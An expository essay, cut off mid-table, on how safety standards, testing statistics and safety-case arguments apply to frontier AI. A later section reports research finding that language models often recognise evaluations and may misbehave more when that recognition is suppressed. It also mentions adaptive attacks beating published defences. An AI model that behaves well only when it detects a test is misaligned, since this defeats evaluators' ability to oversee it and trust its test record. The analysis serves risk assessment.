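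Real decision-makers have more than two options. They can test for longer, release the system to fewer people or add a guard, and any of these may be better than relying on the system immediately, even if p is above the threshold. Doing without the system can also be dangerous if the alternative is a tired human driver. Using the formula also means assuming that the person knows p, which is the hardest assumption to defend for frontier AI.

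### How engineers grade rigour

Engineers sort software functions into a few levels, mainly by how bad a failure would be, and rarely calculate B and L. Each level has its own list of required work.

| Standard | Where engineers use it | Levels, least to most demanding | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in industry | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | How much the safety function must reduce the risk |
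| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A to ASIL D | Severity of injury, exposure to the situation, and how well people can control it |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | E to A | The worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it |

SIL stands for safety integrity level, and ASIL is the automotive version. Under IEC 61508, a function that works continuously at SIL 1 must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each higher level lowers that limit by a factor of ten, so the limit at SIL 4 is one per 100 million hours. The standard also recommends stricter methods at higher levels. Formal methods, which specify and check software mathematically, are recommended at SIL 2 and 3 and "highly recommended" at SIL 4.

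ISO 26262 assigns ASIL D only to functions whose failure could kill someone in a common driving situation, with drivers able to do almost nothing to prevent it. If just one of the three ratings (severity, exposure or controllability) is one class lower, the function drops to ASIL C.

DO-178C assigns Level A to software whose failure could cause a catastrophe. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. Someone other than the author must check 30 of the Level A objectives. Level C tests must run every statement in the code, and Level B tests must also make every decision come out both ways. Level A tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

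Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly stated the general rule in 2013 that confidence in software safety should match how much the software contributes to the risk of the whole system. If a simple, well-tested guard can stop a dangerous output, the main software contributes less risk and may need less rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an AI service also faces ordinary dangers, such as a faulty update that reaches every customer at once. These use up part of the total risk people will accept, which leaves less for the model and makes its own failures more critical, so the model may need more rigour.

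Setting the required level of evidence mainly by the consequences of failure avoids circular reasoning. If developers had to provide evidence in proportion to their own estimate of the risk, an overconfident developer would estimate a low risk, provide little evidence and never discover the mistake. Aviation sets the level by consequences, so an aircraft manufacturer can't move flight-control software to Level D, which requires less evidence, by predicting that the software will work.

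Completing all 71 of DO-178C's objectives does not prove any particular failure rate, and the standard does not claim that it does. Aviation's excellent record is good evidence that the work helps, but that record comes from code that engineers can read. Running every statement is a serious test of an autopilot but nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same few multiplication routines and the behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques do not scale up to provide it.

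### "As low as reasonably practicable"

Integrity levels determine how carefully engineers build and check a system. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal ruled that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may skip a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

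This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE has no formula for how much more. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb, under which a precaution can cost up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public. A measure against a high public risk could be compulsory at £10 million even if its benefits were worth £1 million.

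Some risks are too high to accept whatever the benefits, and others are too low to justify much attention. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives rough figures for both boundaries. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains what operators of sites that could have major chemical accidents must demonstrate at each level of risk.

| Region | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What the operator must do |
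|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk, almost regardless of cost |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Make an argument specific to the site, in proportion to the risk |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Show that the site follows good practice that is current and relevant |

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents with many deaths. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 per year.

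That last figure comes from a political judgment about a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Talk of tolerable risk has a similar history in nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk.

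Public opinion can also override the figures. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for adventure activities, even though the historic risk of death was low. HSE accepted that this reflected how much care people expect from organisations that look after the young. It describes its numbers as guidelines and warns against applying them rigidly.

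### What frontier AI lacks

Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the integrity levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, compares this with nuclear facilities, which fall into hazard categories that each require particular safeguards. Developers of powerful AI instead write their own categories. Even a developer's safety case may lack an analysis of how critical each part is, as Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 did.

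The US proposal would have government scientists, security agencies and health agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. It would help, but six months is very little time to learn which safeguards are adequate. The aviation standards grew out of decades of experience with aircraft that had already flown. Without comparable experience, the agencies could easily publish levels that look precise but are based on guesswork.

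HSE has a partial answer for new technologies. Operators should follow whatever good practice exists, then look for further ways to reduce the risk, and normally adopt them unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. But a precaution adopted by a few careful companies doesn't count as good practice until the regulator has evaluated and recognised it. By that standard, Anthropic's embedded evaluators and OpenAI's dissenting reports are not yet good practice.

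No public authority has settled how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and the lack of safety evidence before release fifth. The two gaps are connected, because a regulator that demanded evidence without setting a limit on risk could not tell when a developer had supplied enough.

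The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, consulting researchers and industry and answering to Parliament. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot currently fill this role because it is not a regulator, and its voluntary arrangements with developers do not guarantee that anyone will act when its assessment of a model differs from the company's.

The strongest reason for giving the decision to governments is the mismatch between who gains and who loses. A company that would lose 99B in a disaster should not choose the threshold for people who would lose 9,999B. But governments know less about the models than the developers do, and they too may want the economic benefits badly enough to tolerate a high risk. American and Chinese companies also develop most of the leading models, so a British limit might do little to protect people in Britain from models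 released abroad.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that outside scrutiny increase as risk grows. Companies would test their own models, qualified third parties would assess them independently, and governments would test for the most consequential risks. Government testing would be compulsory before the release of the most advanced models. Microsoft also wants graduated limits on AI that conducts AI research by itself, and legal powers prepared in advance that could extend to restricting access to computing power.

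The proposal is most persuasive about frontier models. Microsoft wants governments to test them partly because their capabilities may be new and their risks poorly understood. Ignorance of the risks would then be a reason for more scrutiny, so a developer could not get a lighter review by failing to look for problems.

Greater scrutiny still requires a standard for what counts as passing. Microsoft leaves requirements and consequential decisions to governments but wants them to build on existing industry practice and involve industry from the start. This is a sensible way to draw on expertise, but it becomes dangerous if regulators treat what companies already do as proof of what is adequate.

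### When the loss is catastrophic and its probability unknown

Suppose that relying on a model would bring benefits worth 80,000 lives, and that an unsound model would kill everyone alive, roughly eight billion people. L is then 100,000B, and the threshold is about 99.999%. None of the evidence in the AI safety cases and reviews described so far comes close to supporting that much confidence.

Treating human extinction as an infinite loss makes the formula useless, because it would forbid every option. It would allow people to use the model only if they were completely certain that the model wouldn't cause extinction, and no evidence can provide that certainty. It would also forbid them to refuse the model if there were any chance that the model would have prevented some other extinction.

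The British figures give conflicting limits for an AI system that could kill everybody. If the chance of that were one in a million per year, each person's risk would be right at the boundary of "broadly acceptable", yet the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year. One simple way to extend the criterion for industrial accidents is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident with 1,000 deaths would then have a limit of one in 100,000 per year, a hundred times looser than the top claim in Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case. For eight billion deaths the limit would be one in 800 billion per year, 800,000 times stricter than one in a million. HSE meant its accident criterion for major industrial sites, so neither answer has much authority here.

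All of this assumes that somebody knows the probability. On November 30, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to MPs from an AI Security Institute letter about companies using AI to build their next models. The institute called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, according to the transcript published by the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If well-informed people's confidence that a system is sound ranges from 90% to 99.99%, and the threshold is 99%, they cannot use the formula to decide what to do. Averaging their numbers would produce an answer without making anyone better informed.

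A decision-maker could instead plan for the worst plausible case. HSE partly supports this, accepting that uncertainty may require regulators to focus more on a harm's consequences than on its likelihood, and that some consequences are too extreme to risk at any probability. But it also criticises strict limits based on unrealistic worst cases, because they can alarm people needlessly and impose excessive costs. These positions are compatible only if someone can judge which worst cases are realistic, and much of the expert disagreement about advanced AI is over that question.

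In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposed the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, with no mention of probability. Such a principle specifies which outcome is unacceptable, and governments may find it easier to agree on than a numerical probability. They would still need a standard of evidence, because someone has to decide how sure to be that a particular system will stay under control.

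Governments can also ban an activity. British regulations have prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, since 1967, because regulators found no controls they were confident would work. Microsoft wants a discussion of whether the most dangerous AI capabilities should also be banned. The chemical was an easier case because regulators knew how it harmed people, and industry had alternatives. With AI, regulators would have to act before seeing the harm and could ban something valuable by mistake.

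Proportionality is more useful when people apply it to how much they rely on a system. If they cannot raise their confidence from 99% to 99.99%, they may be able to reduce the possible loss from 9,999B to 99B, and then 99% is enough. OpenAI does something like this when it isolates a model during research, though its isolation failed on September 20. The lower loss depends on the isolation working, so the claim that it works needs evidence as strong as the original loss would require.

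This approach also depends on being able to withdraw the system if new evidence is bad. A developer that hosts a model can restrict it or shut it down. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it), other people can keep copies indefinitely. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. A developer planning such a release cannot start with limited reliance and increase it as the evidence improves, so before publishing, it needs the evidence that the worst plausible use would require.

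## How low a failure rate testing can show

A developer that needs very high confidence before an irreversible release usually starts with testing. The best possible result is a long run of tests with no failures, and a short calculation gives the lowest failure rate that run can support.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on any given test with probability p, and the outcome of one test has no effect on the others. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An engineer wants to rule out every value of p that would make a clean run unlikely, and by convention "unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The boundary is where:

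(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and:

n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Engineers count hours of operation instead of tests for systems that run continuously, and "demands" for systems that act only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown.

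| Failure rate to show, at 95% confidence | Clean record required | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 demands | About 30,000 demands | 82 tests a day for a year |
| 1 per 100 million hours (the SIL 4 limit) | About 300 million hours | 34,000 years |
| 1 per billion hours | About 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

Buhl and colleagues wrote an imaginary safety case in which the chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million per year. Confirming that by observation alone would take about 30 million years without such an event.

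A single failure raises the number of tests required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, so an engineer who planned on 30,000 clean tests now needs 47,000 with only that one failure. Higher confidence takes surprisingly few extra tests. About 9.2/p clean tests give 99.99% confidence, so roughly tripling the test run cuts the remaining doubt from one in 20 to one in 10,000.

The 95% confidence figure is misleading because it covers only bad luck in the sample. It does not cover the chance that the tests were unlike real use, or that whoever marked the answers missed a failure, and more tests of the same kind reduce neither risk. The 95% also describes the test procedure, meaning that a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass one time in twenty. To estimate the probability that this particular system is good enough, an assessor also needs a prior, which is a view of the system's likely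 failure rate before the tests began.

### Why testing alone cannot confirm ultra-high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what someone with no useful prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the chance that the software survives another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

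Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An assessor must see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. After testing for only 1,000 hours, an assessor can conclude that the software has an even chance of lasting a million only if they more or less believed it before the tests started.

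Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a requirement as strict as one failure per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy under test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average time to the first failure to 114 years, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

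Engineers can also plot how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the line to estimate how long debugging would take to reach a target rate. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to below 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining bugs almost never cause one.

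A development method's good track record gives only limited confidence in the next system it produces. If all n systems built with the method have succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor with no other information should give the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After ten successes out of ten, that still leaves a one in 12 chance of failure. They think even this is optimistic, because it assumes the new system is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

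Testing can show a very low failure rate for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Computing has also become far cheaper. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing. They objected to readers who had taken their work to set a fixed limit for all software, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

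Once tests are easy to run, though, the weak point becomes the oracle, the means of deciding whether each output was right. A developer can run 30 million prompts through a language model, but a person or program then has to judge 30 million answers. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the upper bound that a clean record supports on the failure rate is twice as high as it would be with a perfect judge. If the judge is another model with the same blind spots, a clean record may be no evidence about the failures that matter.

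According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but another part of the standard recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls, although the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

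### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence from outside the tests can close part of the gap. An assessor might know that the code is simple, that experts have analysed it, or that a similar system has run for years. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to turn this evidence into a complete prior, with a probability for every range of possible failure rates. Hardly anyone can justify such a detailed prior.

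Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, for example "I am 75% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000". Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer given the test results.

This caution requires much more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many demands software must handle without failure before an assessor can give it a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it must handle 4,602. They then kept only the probability that this prior placed in each of three ranges of failure rates. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000,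 depending on where the ranges began and ended. Most of the apparent strength of the 4,602 tests had come from details of the prior that nobody had evidence for.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used the same approach to question the assumption that tests are independent. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If this probability equals the overall failure probability, the tests are independent. At the other extreme, every result repeats the one before, so the first result determines all the rest. A system that fails 1% of the time would have a 99% chance of passing a million tests in a row. An AI benchmark with 30,000 rewordings of the same 100 questions could come close to this extreme.

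Salako and Zhao considered assessors who gave a 5% probability to this sort of clustering. As clean tests accumulated, their worst-case confidence rose, peaked, and then fell towards zero. Confidence falls because even a very good system should fail eventually if the tests are independent. After an extremely long clean run, the better explanation is that the tests are too easy or the oracle is broken.

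The result is less alarming than it looks because it gives the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, and the prior that produces it changes with the length of the test run. A sensible assessor need not hold such a prior, and the result is no reason to discard good test results. Beyond some point, evaluators should put their effort into checking the tests, for instance by planting a known fault and seeing whether the tests catch it.

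*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same two researchers, also supports that lesson. It finds that a few test failures can sometimes justify more confidence in a system than none, because isolated failures among many successes are evidence that the tests do not simply repeat one another.

### Possible perfection

A real chance that the software contains no relevant faults can also keep confidence from falling, because such software can pass any number of sound tests. In the second paper's model, if an assessor is 70% confident beforehand that there are no such faults and assigns a 5% probability to clustering, the worst-case confidence no longer collapses but rises and levels off at about 93%.

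Engineers call such software "possibly perfect". Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use "perfect" to mean only that the software will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. It may still have an ugly screen. Since fault-free software cannot fail in this sense:

probability of failure = probability of failure if faulty × probability of being faulty

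Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a shutdown system is fault-free and thinks that, if it is faulty, it fails once in 1,000 demands. The assessor's probability of failure on the next demand is then one in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 demands without a failure.

The formula is useful at Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One runs on about 100,000 lines of code, and its builders had to show that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The other is much simpler and hard-wired. If both failed once in 1,000 demands, engineers could not multiply the two figures to get one in a million, because a situation that causes one system to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail too. But Littlewood and Rushby prove that they can multiply the first system's failure probability by the probability that the second is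 imperfect. If the probability of imperfection is 1%, the combined probability of failure is at most one in 100,000. In practice, assessors are unsure of both numbers, and their doubts about one may be related to their doubts about the other, which complicates the calculation.

High confidence that software is fault-free does not justify claiming that it is. Among 100 systems correctly assessed as 99% likely to be fault-free, about one has a fault. The average failure rate across the 100 is one in 100,000, but 99 of them never fail and the faulty one fails at a rate of one in 1,000. All the owners have the same evidence, so none can tell from it whether their system is the faulty one.

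More clean tests raise confidence much only if a fault would cause failures often enough for the tests to catch it. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that a system is fault-free, and the system then passes 5,000 tests without a failure. If a fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 tests, confidence rises to 99.9%. If it would cause one in a million, confidence rises only to 90.04%. Nobody knows in advance how rarely an undiscovered fault would cause a failure, so no finite number of tests brings confidence to 100%. A formal proof can justify higher starting confidence, but it applies to a description of the system, which may be wrong.

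Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that this reasoning explains how regulators can certify aircraft after so little testing. A new aircraft type might complete 1,000 test flights before certification, while the whole fleet might eventually make 100 million or more. At first, the regulator needs only enough confidence for a few aircraft to fly for, say, six months. Their record then supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months. The researchers offer this as a theory to test, including by asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

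A company that hosts an AI model could expand access in the same way. The rest of the argument would not apply, because nobody can plausibly claim that a general-purpose model is free of faults. The argument from possible perfection is better suited to the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The rule of three applies only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. Customers keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, so its developer cannot randomly sample those uses in advance.

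Even a narrow system can meet conditions that its tests did not cover. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and by its account they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests came at once that replies were delayed and cars blocked the streets. One car could have passed every test at a dark light without revealing this problem.

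If one prompt in a billion defeats a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker searches deliberately, needs to find it only once, and can then share it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against attacks on language models, most of which were originally reported to let almost no attacks succeed. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time. For safeguards against misuse, the amount of skilled effort an attack took is therefore more informative than a failure rate.

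Updates raise a different problem, because a test record describes only the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, so the developer has to show that the new version is at least as good as the old one before counting the old tests. OpenAI had a relatively mild failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. Automated evaluations and small trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their own model cannot represent a system whose faults change with each update.

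Some models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. More capable models have since replaced it, so current ones may well do better.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) contains some evidence that it may. In about 13% of transcripts from one automated audit, the model remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

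A clean record can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Of 30,000 clean tests, only 3,000 are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit they support for its failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the record supports no limit. Evaluators cannot easily correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Monitoring real use avoids the problem, but it can begin only after people have started to rely on the model.

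### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars are the best public example of what a very large operating record can show. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for American drivers in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

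Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has almost covered that distance. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than it estimates human drivers would have been in over the same distance. Both figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

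The serious-injury result is strong. Up to March, Waymo counted 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than it expected of human drivers, a reduction of 94%. That implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Luck may have kept the count that low, but the 95% upper bound on the true figure is still below eight, a reduction of about 84%. The main remaining doubt is whether 50 is the right estimate for human drivers.

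TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that covered roughly 50 million miles. The study also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06. This reduction is smaller than those Waymo reports, but it does not contradict them, because Waymo's larger reductions are for crashes that hurt people.

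A lower death rate is harder to show than a lower rate of serious injuries. RAND's figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, but in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco killed someone by crashing into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. Although Waymo was not to blame, the death counts because the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's mileage alone therefore does not yet show that its cars are involved in fewer deaths than the average human driver. The drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, assuming that fewer serious injuries go with fewer deaths.

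The totals also hide differences between places. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception to the insurers' result. By March, Austin accounted for only 7% of Waymo's miles. If human drivers there have serious crashes at the average rate for the five cities, they would have had between three and four over that distance, so even a perfect record in Austin could barely show that Waymo was safer. Atlanta had a third of Austin's mileage, so a perfect record there could not show it at all. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), which makes the record poor evidence about rural roads.

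Waymo bases its decisions to deploy on more than mileage. According to its account of its safety data, it treats the mileage figures as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to assess whether its system is ready. It had none of these miles when it first sent out cars without drivers, so it had to judge their readiness by other means.

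## Confidence in the argument and the doubts that remain

When a company cannot test for long enough to support a claim, as Waymo could not before its first driverless trips, it has to rely on an argument. Readers then need to know how much confidence the argument deserves, which they cannot learn from any probability stated in its conclusion.

### The probability in a claim and confidence in the argument

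A claim can include a probability, such as a chance of disaster below one in ten million per year, and assessors can separately state their confidence in the argument for that claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare that confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If her past predictions of sun were wrong one time in 20, she might say she is 95% confident that tomorrow will be sunny.

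A little algebra shows why the second figure can matter more. If c is the confidence in the argument, x the yearly chance of disaster if the argument is right, and q the chance if it is wrong, then:

chance of disaster = c × x + (1 − c) × q

If x is one in ten million, as in Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case, c is 95%, and q is one in 1,000, the chance of disaster is about one in 20,000 per year, 500 times the claimed limit. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so lowering x would hardly help. Raising c to 99% would cut the chance to about one in 100,000.

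Developers often have to trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it, because the same evidence supports a strong claim less well than a weak one. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that "the system poses no cyber risk" with a weaker, more easily supported claim that the probability of losses above some amount is below some percentage.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example using safety integrity levels (SILs). Assessors might be 90% confident that a system meets SIL 3 (under one dangerous failure per 10 million hours) and, after some further modelling, 99% confident that it is better than SIL 2 (under one per million). Suppose a system that misses the stated level fails once in 10,000 hours. Someone who heard only the SIL 3 claim would have to allow for about one failure per 100,000 hours, while someone who heard only the SIL 2 claim would have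 to allow for about one per 500,000. The weaker claim gives better assurance here because it leaves 1% doubt rather than 10%. Both claims can be true of the same system, so a developer could publish both.

Narrowing a claim can justify more confidence in it, but a claim can become too narrow to be useful. For example, a developer could be almost certain that its model will not cause a disaster in its first hour of use, yet that claim would not help anyone decide whether to release it.

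### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building confidence, Assurance 2.0, has three stages. Developers first build a positive case for a claim. They and outside critics then search the case for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Finally, someone assesses the doubts that remain and decides whether to accept them.

In the positive case, every step of reasoning should be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must also be true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, the step has a gap that may hide a safety flaw. Developers close the gap with a side-claim, which states what else must be true for the conclusion to follow.

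Barrett and colleagues tried this on a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Feakins and colleagues criticise that template because one of its claims, that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues supplied a hypothetical argument. Part of it claims that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days:

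- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of finding that the top safety claim is false.
- Side-claim: these activities follow one another without delay.

Without the side-claim the argument fails, because three prompt activities with a weekend between them take more than a week.

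Each subclaim at the bottom needs evidence, and in Assurance 2.0 the strength of that evidence depends on how well it distinguishes the claim from its opposite. One measure, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, compares the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true with the probability if the claim is false. Suppose evaluators think it equally likely that a model has a dangerous skill or lacks it, and the model then fails a test of the skill. A model without the skill would fail 95% of the time. If a skilled model would also fail half the time because of clumsy prompting, the evaluators' confidence that the skill is absent should rise only from 50% to 66%. If a skilled model would fail just 5% of the time, the same result should raise their confidence to 95%.

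This is also why Bloomfield and Rushby want varied evidence. After a hundred successful tests, another success of the same kind is no surprise and adds little. A different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code, could more easily have revealed a problem.

### The search for defeaters

Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters into three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For the subclaim about detection within a day, it might be a record of earlier attacks that stayed hidden for weeks. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, for instance because nobody kept proper records of a shutdown drill. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from evidence to claim. For example, a successful drill would not show what executives would do in a real emergency, when they might hesitate to shut down a profitable model.

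Assurance 2.0 treats a claim with an unresolved defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it. If investigation shows that the defeater is mistaken, the developer records why and the claim counts as supported again. If the defeater is sound, the developer has to change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt if it is minor. A sound defeater does not usually prove the claim false. For example, even if monitoring took two days to detect an attack, the model could still be offline within seven days if staff revised the safety case quickly.

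People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, which makes them poor judges of its weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the work as in a court, with one side arguing for the system and the other against it. The critics should include both outsiders and colleagues who did not work on the case. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers of the safety case found a risk of accidental launch.

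An engineer interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) described a similar experience. The engineer's company had written a safety case for each release of a product. The first time staff deliberately looked for reasons to doubt one, they found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, and about 12 of these were not easy to fix. This is only one person's account, but the earlier cases probably did not justify much confidence.

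There is no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Researchers also disagree about whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or merely restore it. The answer probably depends on what people believed beforehand. People who had already allowed for undiscovered problems have reason to become more confident when a hard search finds none. But if they had never considered that there might be any, they were too confident before the search, and it only makes their existing confidence more reasonable.

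Counting defeaters is a poor substitute for judging them. Some engineers report the fraction they have resolved, such as 12 out of 15, but anyone can raise that score by adding and resolving trivial ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about these "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording each defeater's rationale, assumptions and potential impact, so that reviewers can check why the developer dismissed it.

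### Residual doubt and indefeasible confidence

Some defeaters remain unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three kinds of residual doubt, and Barrett and colleagues tentatively add a fourth, contextual doubt. The examples here apply these categories to the seven-day argument.

| Kind of doubt | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
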